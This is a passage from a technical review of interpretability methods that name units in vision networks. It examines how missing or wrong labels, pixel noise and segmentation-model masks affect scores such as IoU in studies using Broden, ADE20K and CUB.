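(The paper calls activation coverage "recall" and detection accuracy "precision", because it treats the concept as a prediction of when the unit will be active. Many other papers use the two words the other way round.)

The first two rows follow from the lamp example. Randomly missing labels don't change detection accuracy on average, so accuracy is about as likely to rise as to fall in any one trial, which explains the 45.7%. Extra labels can only increase the labelled part of the active area, so activation coverage never falls.

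Accuracy fails both tests. It is the share of inputs on which the unit and the label agree, including those where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. INVERT's version of AUC detects extra labels but often misses missing ones, and a version with the roles of unit and concept swapped has the opposite weakness. IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and two other measures pass both tests.

Cosine similarity changes when a constant is added to a unit's activations, a flaw that these tests don't reveal. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of units with known concepts, cosine similarity's score for picking out the right concepts fell from 0.90 to 0.04, where 1 is perfect. The other measures' results didn't change at all. Adding a constant doesn't change what a unit responds to, and a later layer can easily cancel it out. Correlation is safer because it subtracts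 each unit's average first, and it is otherwise the same calculation.

### Why rare concepts hide the damage

Most of the failures come from concepts that appear in few inputs. Suppose 10 of 10,000 pictures show a lamp and a unit responds to exactly those 10. If five of the lamp labels are missing, the unit and the labels still agree on 9,995 pictures, so accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.95%, but the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

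Oikarinen and colleagues measured this with their ideal units. The table shows how far each rescaled score falls when half of the labels are missing:

| Share of inputs with the concept | IoU | Accuracy | AUC, as INVERT uses it | Correlation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.166 | 0.211 | 0.146 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.156 | 0.147 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
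| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.147 | 0.146 |

AUC compares pictures that have the label with pictures that don't. If a picture of a kitchen loses its label, it joins thousands of other pictures without the label, so it has little effect on the score. A picture that wrongly gains the label has more effect, because the labelled group may have only a few dozen members. This is why AUC, as INVERT uses it, falls by 0.25 when wrong labels double the number of labelled pictures, however rare the concept is.

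The average scene in Broden appears in about one in 468 of the pictures with scene labels. At that frequency, if half of the "kitchen" labels were missing, the AUC of a perfect kitchen unit would fall by about 0.0005, too little to notice.

IoU passed on average but did badly in one setting. For the output units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, it detected missing labels in only 56.8% of cases. Oikarinen and colleagues also derive that removing labels at random always lowers the expected IoU. Each unit was tested with only one random set of removals, so chance likely explains the exceptions. When a unit is active on only a few pictures, missing labels make its IoU erratic more than they lower it. Suppose a unit is active on four pictures, all of kitchens, and the dataset has 100 kitchens. The IoU is 0.04. If half of the kitchen labels are removed, the IoU falls to 2/52, or 0.038, if two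 of the four pictures keep their label, but rises to 3/51, or 0.059, if three do.

Two further checks suggest that the results depend little on the details of the tests. In one network, IoU detected the change for 92% of units even when only a quarter of the labels were missing. Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the random changes with real categories from WordNet, using the next broader category for extra labels and the largest subcategory for missing ones. IoU detected 99.8% of the substitutions with broader categories and 91.6% of those with narrower ones, close to its results with random labels.

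These tests all used labels for whole inputs, not masks. With masks, an annotator who overlooks one large dog removes thousands of neighbouring pixels, so the same percentage of missing labels would probably change IoU less predictably. For the hidden layers, the researchers also treated the concept with the highest IoU as the correct one, which may have made IoU more likely to pass the tests.

### The price of noticing

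These results suggest that IoU copes poorly with bad labels. A measure passes the missing-labels test if its score falls when labels are missing, and the calculation is the same whether the description is too narrow or an annotator missed some objects. A unit that responds to all lamps gets the same score if the labels are meant to cover only half the lamps as it does if they are meant to cover all of them but miss half.

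A measure that fails the test is less affected by careless annotation. Oikarinen and colleagues make this point about methods that generate pictures of a concept and treat every other picture in a dataset as an example without it. Some of those other pictures will show the concept, so labels will be missing, and a measure that they don't affect much is then desirable. Oikarinen and colleagues still advise against relying on such a measure alone, because it can't rule out a description that is too narrow.

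A researcher who suspects that labels are missing can partly correct for this by having people check only the unit's active area. Random losses distort activation coverage, which depends only on labels where the unit is active. In the lamp example with half of the labels missing, activation coverage is 0.25 and detection accuracy is 0.2. Someone who checks the 200 active pixels finds lamps on 100 of them, which corrects activation coverage to 0.5. Combining this with the original detection accuracy of 0.2 gives an IoU of 0.167, the same as with complete labels.

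This saves a lot of work, but it doesn't help if annotators mostly missed lamps that the unit also misses. Detection accuracy is then too high, and someone has to look for lamps where the unit is inactive to correct it. The checker should also look for the competing concepts, since correcting only the leading concept's labels would create a new imbalance.

### How many of Broden's labels are wrong?

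There is little direct evidence on how label errors affect the scores. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, came across errors in Broden's labels while working on something else. Their method hides a concept, such as a smile, in a set of pictures and measures how the network's output changes. When they used Broden's concepts to compare it with older methods, the first results were inconsistent.

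The researchers suspected that SigLIP, the model they used to match words with pictures, did not recognise some of the concepts, so they tested how well it separated the pictures with each label from those without it. When they looked at the pictures for the concepts with the worst results, they found that the labels were wrong. They judged 27 of the 170 concepts to be mislabelled and dropped them.

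The 27 include four scenes (bathroom, bedroom, dining room and street), one texture ("blotchy") and many small things such as eyes, eyebrows, knobs, faucets and candlesticks, but no colours.

The collection is a repackaged version of Broden, the dataset that Network Dissection uses. Other researchers had prepared it for a different method. It is made of image crops and has far fewer concepts than the 1,197 in the original. Tokas and colleagues don't say whether the errors were already in Broden or arose in the repackaging. Cropping could have caused some of them. If a crop from a photograph of a bedroom shows only a curtain, the label "bedroom" looks wrong, although it was right for the whole photograph. A crop that is slightly out of place can also easily miss a small object. But an annotator could just as well have put the wrong name on a candlestick. Tracing a sample of the bad crops back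 to the original masks would show where the errors arose.

The one-in-six figure is not an error rate for labels, because Tokas and colleagues inspected only the concepts that did worst and don't report what share of each concept's pictures was wrong. They would have missed a concept with a moderate number of errors. Their check does show that some widely shared Broden labels are bad enough to spoil an experiment. That is a good reason to look at a sample of pictures before believing that a unit detects candlesticks, but not to lower confidence in all of Broden's labels by a sixth.

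### Completing the labels of 1,050 pictures

The other evidence concerns ADE20K, one of Broden's main sources. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) examined how often a unit is active on pictures that don't show the concept it is named after, which they call the error margin. They used a ResNet50V2 trained to recognise ADE20K's scenes, and had already named the 64 units of its last hidden layer by another method.

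Missing labels are especially harmful to a measure of this kind. If 100 of 1,000 pictures show a building and annotators labelled only 60 of them, the other 40 count as pictures without buildings. A perfect building unit would then appear to respond wrongly to 40 of the 940 pictures without a building label, an error rate of 4.3% instead of 0.

Dalal and colleagues first estimated the error margins on pictures they found by searching Google Images for each concept. They planned to check the estimates on ADE20K, but judged that its annotations, though rich, were "still too incomplete". They therefore had Mechanical Turk workers add labels to 1,050 randomly chosen pictures. Five workers labelled each of 35 batches of 30 pictures, ticking every concept that applied from a list of 33. The new labels are for whole pictures, so they could not replace the masks that IoU needs.

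Here are some of the error margins, counting a unit as active above 20% of its highest value:

| Concept | Google Images | ADE20K with added labels |
|---|---|---|
| Building (two units active together) | 12.3% | 5.2% |
| Central reservation | 58.0% | 34.3% |
| Buffet | 12.4% | 25.8% |
| Crosswalk | 6.8% | 16.4% |

Dalal and colleagues expected the margins on ADE20K to be no higher than those on Google Images, and tested this for each of the 33 concepts at four activation levels. The margin was significantly lower on ADE20K in 72 of the 132 tests. They conclude that the Google estimates are reliable. That seems too generous for buffets and crosswalks, whose margins were more than twice as high on ADE20K.

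Comparing ADE20K before and after workers completed its labels would better show how much the missing labels mattered, but the study compares the completed pictures with Google Images instead. The researchers did try to use ADE20K's original labels as a complete record of what the pictures show, and decided that they could not.

The added labels may also contain errors. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people who chose from a list of 32 concepts found only 57% of those present. Five such workers would miss only about 1.5% if their misses were independent, but in practice they probably overlook the same small objects. If each worker wrongly ticked an absent concept 2% of the time, accepting every tick would add a wrong label to nearly 10% of the pictures without that concept. For a concept that appears in 1% of pictures, wrong labels would then outnumber right ones by almost ten to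 one. Requiring three workers to agree would remove nearly all of these wrong labels, but would also discard objects that only one or two people noticed. Dalal and colleagues don't describe a rule for combining the workers' answers.

The list made disagreement likely because some of its labels overlapped, such as "road" and "route", or "building", "skyscraper" and "edifice and skyscraper". A worker who ticked "road" might easily have left "route" blank, which would then count as a missing label.

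### Noise in the pictures

The name given to a unit can also change when every label is right. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) kept the masks the same, added a small random amount to every pixel value and ran the naming methods again. The noise is hardly visible at the lowest levels tested. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.02 is about 5 of the 255 steps between black and white.

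The noise altered the activation maps of a VGG-16 network trained on scenes, and with them the threshold for each unit and the shape of its active area. In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units, the names changed as follows:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Network Dissection | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.03 | 10.4% | 35.9% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

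MILAN writes a short description of a unit, such as "top of a building", from the pictures that activate it most. Noise of 0.02 can change up to 28% of MILAN's names, a figure Srivastava and colleagues emphasise in their summary. With Network Dissection and Broden's masks, the same noise changed about 31 of the 512 names (about 6%).

The two columns are not fully comparable because they count changes differently. For Network Dissection, any new name counted as a change, even one that meant nearly the same. For MILAN, a change counted only if the similarity of the two descriptions fell below a limit the researchers had set by comparing 500 pairs by hand. MILAN's figures are higher despite this stricter test, probably because MILAN depends on a few top pictures, whose order can change with a little noise, whereas Network Dissection adds up pixels over all of Broden.

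Noise changed more names in deeper layers. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it changed under 1% of the names Network Dissection gave to units in a middle layer, 6% in a later one and about 18% in the last. When Srivastava and colleagues drew the noise from two values instead of a bell curve, noise of 0.05 changed 42% of the names in the last layer. Changes designed to mislead Network Dissection altered far more names than random noise did, though colour and texture names withstood them better than names of the other four types.

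Noise and annotation errors probably affect many of the same units, namely those whose two best concepts have nearly equal scores. Publishing each unit's second-best concept and its score would show which units these are, and would require no extra computation because Network Dissection already calculates both.

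## Can labels produced by models replace human annotation?

Drawing outlines by hand is slow, which is one reason researchers keep reusing Broden. A segmentation model, a network trained to mark what each pixel shows, can label thousands of new pictures in minutes. Such models still learn from outlines that people drew, but nobody has to label the particular pictures a researcher uses for probing. Other methods don't need pixel labels and compare pictures with words instead.

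### Masks from a fixed list of words

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues replaced Broden's masks with the output of the segmentation network from *Unified Perceptual Parsing*. This let them test a scene network on held-out photographs from Places365, which have scene names but no object outlines. They could also test a network that generates pictures, even though nobody can annotate those pictures in advance. When they switched off 20 units that matched trees, the number of tree pixels in 10,000 generated pictures, as counted by a segmentation network, fell by 53.3%.

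The segmentation network has a fixed vocabulary of 335 objects, 1,452 parts and 25 materials, with no textures or scenes. Bau and colleagues added 11 colour names from a lookup table, as in Broden. They also added the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object as four separate parts. If they did this for all 335 objects, 1,340 of the 1,452 parts are halves that no annotator named. Some of the part units they counted may therefore match something like "top of a car".

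The model's masks overlapped only partly with human masks, with an average IoU of 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. If a unit outlined an average object exactly as a person would, it would score only 23.4% against the model's masks, while an equally good unit for an average material would score 54.2%. The masks for common objects are probably much better than average, but this difference between concept types is another reason not to compare scores across them.

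Researchers can still use human labels to check unit names that come from a model's masks. One unit had an IoU of 9.0% with the model's masks for airplanes. Bau and colleagues then tested it on ImageNet images, which already had class labels. The unit's highest activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This confirms that the unit is a good indicator of airplanes, but not that the model outlined them correctly.

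### Masks for any word

Open-vocabulary segmentation models don't need a fixed list of concepts. Many build on CLIP or similar networks and can mark things never outlined in their training data. La Rosa and Gilpin used one called CAT-Seg to score units in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*.

The researcher writes one or more lists of words, such as one of birds and one of their parts. For each list, CAT-Seg gives every pixel the word that fits it best, and a program turns the result into one mask per word. The program then uses the beam search described earlier to search for the formula of up to three words whose mask best overlaps the unit's active area. Because each list produces its own masks, the same pixel can be labeled "blue bird" from one list and "bird's wing" from another.

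Producing the masks took La Rosa and Gilpin about 15 to 20 minutes on one graphics card for most of the datasets they tried. Memory limits the length of the word list, because the model first calculates a score for every word at every pixel. For a 512-by-512-pixel picture and 10,000 words, those scores alone would take up about 10 gigabytes.

### The same pictures, labelled by people and by a model

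La Rosa and Gilpin used ADE20K, whose pictures people had already labelled, to test whether model masks make the explanations worse. They gave CAT-Seg the 150 words used in ADE20K's human labels and explained the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. They divided each unit's activations into five ranges and looked for a formula for each range. They also tried a fixed-vocabulary model trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

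The first three numeric columns give the average IoU. The last gives the share of concepts that appeared in both the explanations from human masks and those from CAT-Seg's masks.

| Activation range | Human masks | Fixed vocabulary | Open vocabulary | Shared concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 | 86% |
| Second | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 91% |
| Third | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.105 | 82% |
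| Fourth | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 70% |
| Highest | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 | 56% |

(For the third range, the paper's main table repeats CAT-Seg's figure from the second. The 0.105 comes from the appendix.)

La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that model masks do not make the explanations significantly worse. The averages give this only limited support, because each method is scored against its own masks. The IoU is 0.079 with CAT-Seg's masks and 0.070 with human masks, so the units' active areas overlap CAT-Seg's masks slightly better, which could happen even if those masks were less accurate. A stricter test would score the formulas found with CAT-Seg on the human masks for the same pictures.

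The explanations also agree most in the lowest range, where they are least meaningful. In that range, the search often finds no real match and falls back on a default formula that is nearly the same for every unit. The default formulas from the two sets of labels differ only in one concept, which is "building" with human masks and "person" with CAT-Seg's. Agreement is lowest in the highest range, the range researchers usually use to name a unit.

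Still, 56% is not as bad as it sounds, because many units have several formulas with almost equal scores. Any small change to the masks will therefore change some of the words, just as resampling Broden's pictures changed some units' names. To judge the 56%, we would need to know how many concepts two teams of human annotators would share if they labelled the same pictures independently.

### Why the explanations differ

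La Rosa and Gilpin traced the differences in the highest range to several causes. One is granularity, meaning how broad or narrow a label is. For one unit, the human masks gave "cdplayer" and the model masks gave "videoplayer". Both labels probably refer to the same kind of box, which could be called a media player. Someone who saw only one of the explanations would therefore get a name that is too specific, although the unit hasn't gained a second meaning.

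To find such cases, they searched WordNet for a broader word that covers both of the differing words. They ignored very general words such as "furnishing" and "container", since almost any two objects share one. They then relabelled the pictures with the broader words and started again. After three rounds, the 150 concepts had become 101.

| Relation between the differing concepts | Share of all concepts |
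|---|---|
| WordNet has a suitable broader word | 4% |
| They occur together in over 75% of the relevant pictures | 8% |
| They occur together in over 50% | 17% |
| They rarely or never occur together | 19% |

La Rosa and Gilpin count the first two rows as differences in granularity. The second includes pairs such as "mountain" and "hill", but also "traffic light" and "road", which differ in more than how broad they are. They attribute the last two rows to gaps in the word list. In one example, the two methods chose different concepts and different pictures, but all the pictures shared a visual pattern that had no label. (The four shares add up to 48%, although only 44% of the concepts differed. The paper does not explain this.)

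Merging a third of the vocabulary therefore reduced the disagreement by only 4 percentage points. WordNet misses some obvious pairs, such as "cushion" and "pillow", so the true share of near-synonyms is probably higher. But the "cdplayer" case is not typical, and synonyms do not explain most of the differences.

Some differences were mistakes by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin say these mistakes are easy to spot by looking at the pictures. That is true for one unit, but a researcher with 2,048 units to name is unlikely to look at the pictures for every unit.

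### A network that recognises birds

The case for model labels is strongest where no suitable human masks exist. La Rosa and Gilpin used ADE20K and its human masks to probe a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Some of the best matches in the highest activation range were "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22.

They call these hallucinations of the bird network. The measurement may well be correct, since a unit that normally responds to green foliage could also be active on green cloth. But "pool table" is not a useful name for the unit, because the network's own pictures contain no pool tables.

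For the open-vocabulary test, they used CUB's pictures and wrote lists of species ("black footed albatross"), colours ("blue bird"), shapes ("long-legged bird"), parts ("bird's wing") and features of parts ("curved bird's bill"). They took most of these terms from the categories CUB's annotators had used, so people had supplied much of the vocabulary even though a model drew the masks. They also included words from ADE20K to describe the background.

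Here are the results for the highest activation range, with the ratings of explanations on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Human masks, ADE20K pictures | Fixed vocabulary, CUB pictures | Open vocabulary, CUB pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.052 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| Activation coverage | 0.144 | 0.674 | 0.188 |
| Detection accuracy | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.131 |
| Relevance | 1.51 | 2.59 | 4.30 |
| Alignment | 3.17 | 3.83 | 3.32 |
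| Precision | 3.08 | 3.22 | 3.27 |

The fixed-vocabulary model had no labels for kinds or parts of birds, so it mostly produced the label "bird". This explains why about two thirds of a unit's active area was on the labelled concept, but the unit covered only 3% of that concept's pixels. A unit that responds to yellow wings would give similar figures when scored against "bird".

The ratings came from 100 people recruited online. La Rosa and Gilpin excluded three of them for answering too fast. The raters judged how many of the concepts in an explanation appeared in the unit's active areas (alignment), had the right level of detail (precision) and helped with the network's task (relevance). Each explanation came with pictures from the dataset used to produce it, and the raters judged the three methods on different units.

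The open vocabulary's large lead in relevance is weak evidence that its names are correct. "Curved bird's bill" is relevant to telling birds apart even if the unit responds to feet, and "pool table" is irrelevant even if the unit does respond to pool tables. Bird words assigned to units at random would probably also have scored high. Alignment is closer to a test of correctness, and on that measure the open vocabulary was barely ahead of the human masks (3.32 against 3.17) and well behind the single word "bird" (3.83). Alignment favors one-word explanations, because a rater has to count either all of their concepts as present or none.

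The word lists had also been refined over several rounds with CAT-Seg. When La Rosa and Gilpin gave the same lists to four other segmentation models, the average IoU in the highest range was between 0.042 and 0.068, compared with 0.077 for CAT-Seg. They expect lists adapted to each model to do better. If so, the score partly depends on how well the researcher has learned to word the lists for a particular model.

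The bird study does show that task-specific words produce explanations that people can connect with the task. For a specialised network, this improves on probing with pictures of rooms and streets.

### Adding a missing word

When a concept is missing from the vocabulary, a researcher using model-generated masks can add the word, regenerate the masks for the expanded list and repeat the search, rather than having to find annotators to go through all the images again.

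La Rosa and Gilpin tried this on a unit of the scene network that seemed to respond to shops or shop windows. ADE20K has no label for either, and with both kinds of mask the search returned its label for brand names, with an IoU of 0.093. After they added the missing words, the search returned those instead and the IoU rose.

They argue that the explanation stays faithful because the search discards any added word that doesn't fit the unit better than the existing ones. This protects against wrong words, but the person chose the new words after looking at the pictures that activate the unit most strongly, and the program scored them on the same dataset, which favours words that fit by chance. Checking the new formula on fresh pictures would be expensive with human annotators but almost free with a segmentation model.

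Adding a word can also change the masks of other words. CAT-Seg makes all the words in a list compete for each pixel, so adding "shop window" takes pixels from "building" and "windowpane", and may also affect unrelated words where the model was unsure. In these experiments, La Rosa and Gilpin saw changes only in the concepts that the formulas exclude with AND NOT. They warn that a word that greatly improves the list could have larger effects.

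### Lists with gaps, and words for patterns

This competition for pixels is a problem when the list is incomplete. A human annotator can leave an unfamiliar object blank, but CAT-Seg must give every pixel a word from the list. If the list has only "cat", "dog" and "car", a tree will get one of these labels. Adding "other" or "background" helps only if the segmentation model learned to use such words. A list with both "animal" and "cat" also causes a problem, because a cat pixel can receive only one of the two. La Rosa and Gilpin recommend putting broad and narrow words in separate lists.

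Pascal VOC has labels for only 20 kinds of object, and its results probably show the effect of gaps in the word list. For a sample of 50 units from the scene network, CAT-Seg's masks gave an average IoU of 0.189 in the lowest activation range, compared with 0.077 for human masks. In the highest range, CAT-Seg's masks averaged 0.051 and human masks 0.077. Masks that spread over unlabelled parts of the picture would have this effect, since they overlap more with weak, widespread activity and less with strong, local activity. La Rosa and Gilpin describe the results across their datasets as comparable, and the scores vary a lot between units, but a short word list is clearly a risk.

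The segmentation models are also weak on textures. They insert each word into fixed phrases such as "a photo of a {}", which suit nouns like "dog" and "lamp" better than adjectives like "striped" and "blotchy". When La Rosa and Gilpin tried other phrases, the masks got worse, probably because the models had been tuned on the original ones. Parts also need careful wording. Adding "bird's" before the name of a part improved the masks.

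The close agreement on ADE20K cannot be assumed to hold for all six of Broden's concept types, because the 150 words in that comparison name objects and surroundings, such as beds, walls and sky, but no textures, colours or scenes. The bird lists included colours and patterns, but there were no human masks to compare them with.

### When the unit and the segmentation model make the same mistake

Human annotators and segmentation models both make mistakes, but a segmentation model's mistakes could be worse for naming units because the model and the network under study may rely on the same misleading cues.

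Suppose a unit is active on all 100 pixels that show lamps and on another 50 that show pale vases. With correct labels, its IoU with "lamp" is 100/150, or 0.67. If a careless annotator labels 50 pixels of wall as lamps, the IoU falls to 100/200, or 0.5. But if a segmentation model labels the 50 vase pixels as lamps, the IoU rises to 1. Both errors affect 50 pixels, but the second makes a flawed lamp unit look perfect because the model and the unit confuse the same vases with lamps. Adding more pictures won't help, because the model will label the vases in them as lamps too.

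Using several segmentation models would help only if their mistakes differ. When two models share training data and a basic design, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. In the highest range on ADE20K, the open-vocabulary model OpenSeed scored 0.064 and the fixed-vocabulary model 0.065, while the other four scored between 0.075 and 0.082. OpenSeed and the fixed-vocabulary model both learned from COCO and share the same basic design, which La Rosa and Gilpin suggest explains their similar scores.

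A sensible compromise is to let a model label all the pictures and have people check a random sample of its masks, both where the unit is active and where it isn't.

### Newer segmentation models

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model from Meta that marks every object that matches a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus" or "striped cat". Its main training set has 52 million masks for 4 million phrases. People checked the first masks, then language models trained on their decisions did much of the checking, while human annotators handled the hardest cases. A second set of 1.4 billion masks involved no people.

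SAM 3 avoids two of CAT-Seg's problems. *CoCo-SAM3* (2026) explains that SAM 3 produces a separate mask for each phrase and a confidence score for whether the concept is present. A pixel can therefore be both "animal" and "cat", and a tree need not receive any label if no phrase names trees. The drawback is computing time. Carion and colleagues report 30 milliseconds per picture on a fast graphics card. If every phrase took that long, labelling 60,000 pictures with 1,197 concepts would take about 25 days, though reusing the analysis of each picture for all the phrases should shorten this considerably.

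Carion and colleagues point out that a phrase can have several correct masks, since "mirror" may or may not include the frame. SAM 3 also accepts only noun phrases, so "striped" has to become something like "striped cloth", which is a narrower concept. It can also fail on small parts. *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts with Segment Anything Model* (2026) reports that SAM 3 produced no masks for "iris" or "sclera" (the white of the eye). Close-up pictures of eyes are an unusual test, but researchers who study face or medical networks would need words like these.

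No published study appears to have used SAM 3 to name single units yet. In the closest work, *ESSI*, Baker (2026) starts with a word and looks for matching sparse autoencoder features in an image-generating network. He generates images of 20 kinds of object, marks the object in each with SAM 3, and ranks the features by how much larger their share of the total activity is on that object than on the others. He then keeps the fewest top-ranked features that distinguish the object from its surroundings almost as well as all the features together.

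Comparing the object with its surroundings in the same picture is a good way to keep the background from influencing the result. But if SAM 3 misses a horse completely, the horse's pixels count as surroundings when Baker chooses the number of features, so the segmentation error counts against the correct features.

### Doing without masks

Methods that match pictures with text avoid segmentation. *CLIP-Dissect* needs only a set of unlabelled pictures and a list of words. MILAN writes its own descriptions, so it doesn't need the list. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) also covers Describe-and-Dissect, in which one model describes each picture that most activates a unit and a language model combines the descriptions. Methods that write descriptions can name patterns that no list includes, such as the vertical rails that Mu and Andreas noticed.

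These methods can't measure how much the unit's active area overlaps with the thing named. CLIP-Dissect compares words with whole pictures, so if a stove unit and a kitchen-floor unit are most active on the same photographs, it will probably label both "kitchen". Describing only the active part of each picture would help distinguish the two units, but would still not show how many stoves the stove unit misses.

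The loss hardly matters for scenes, because scene labels apply to the whole picture. Text matching also works for units that output only one number per picture and so have no outline to score.

La Rosa and Gilpin regard the two approaches as complementary because they measure different things. The approaches could also be combined: a text method could suggest words for a unit, including words nobody had thought to list, and a segmentation model could then draw masks for those words on new images to test whether the unit is active in the masked regions.
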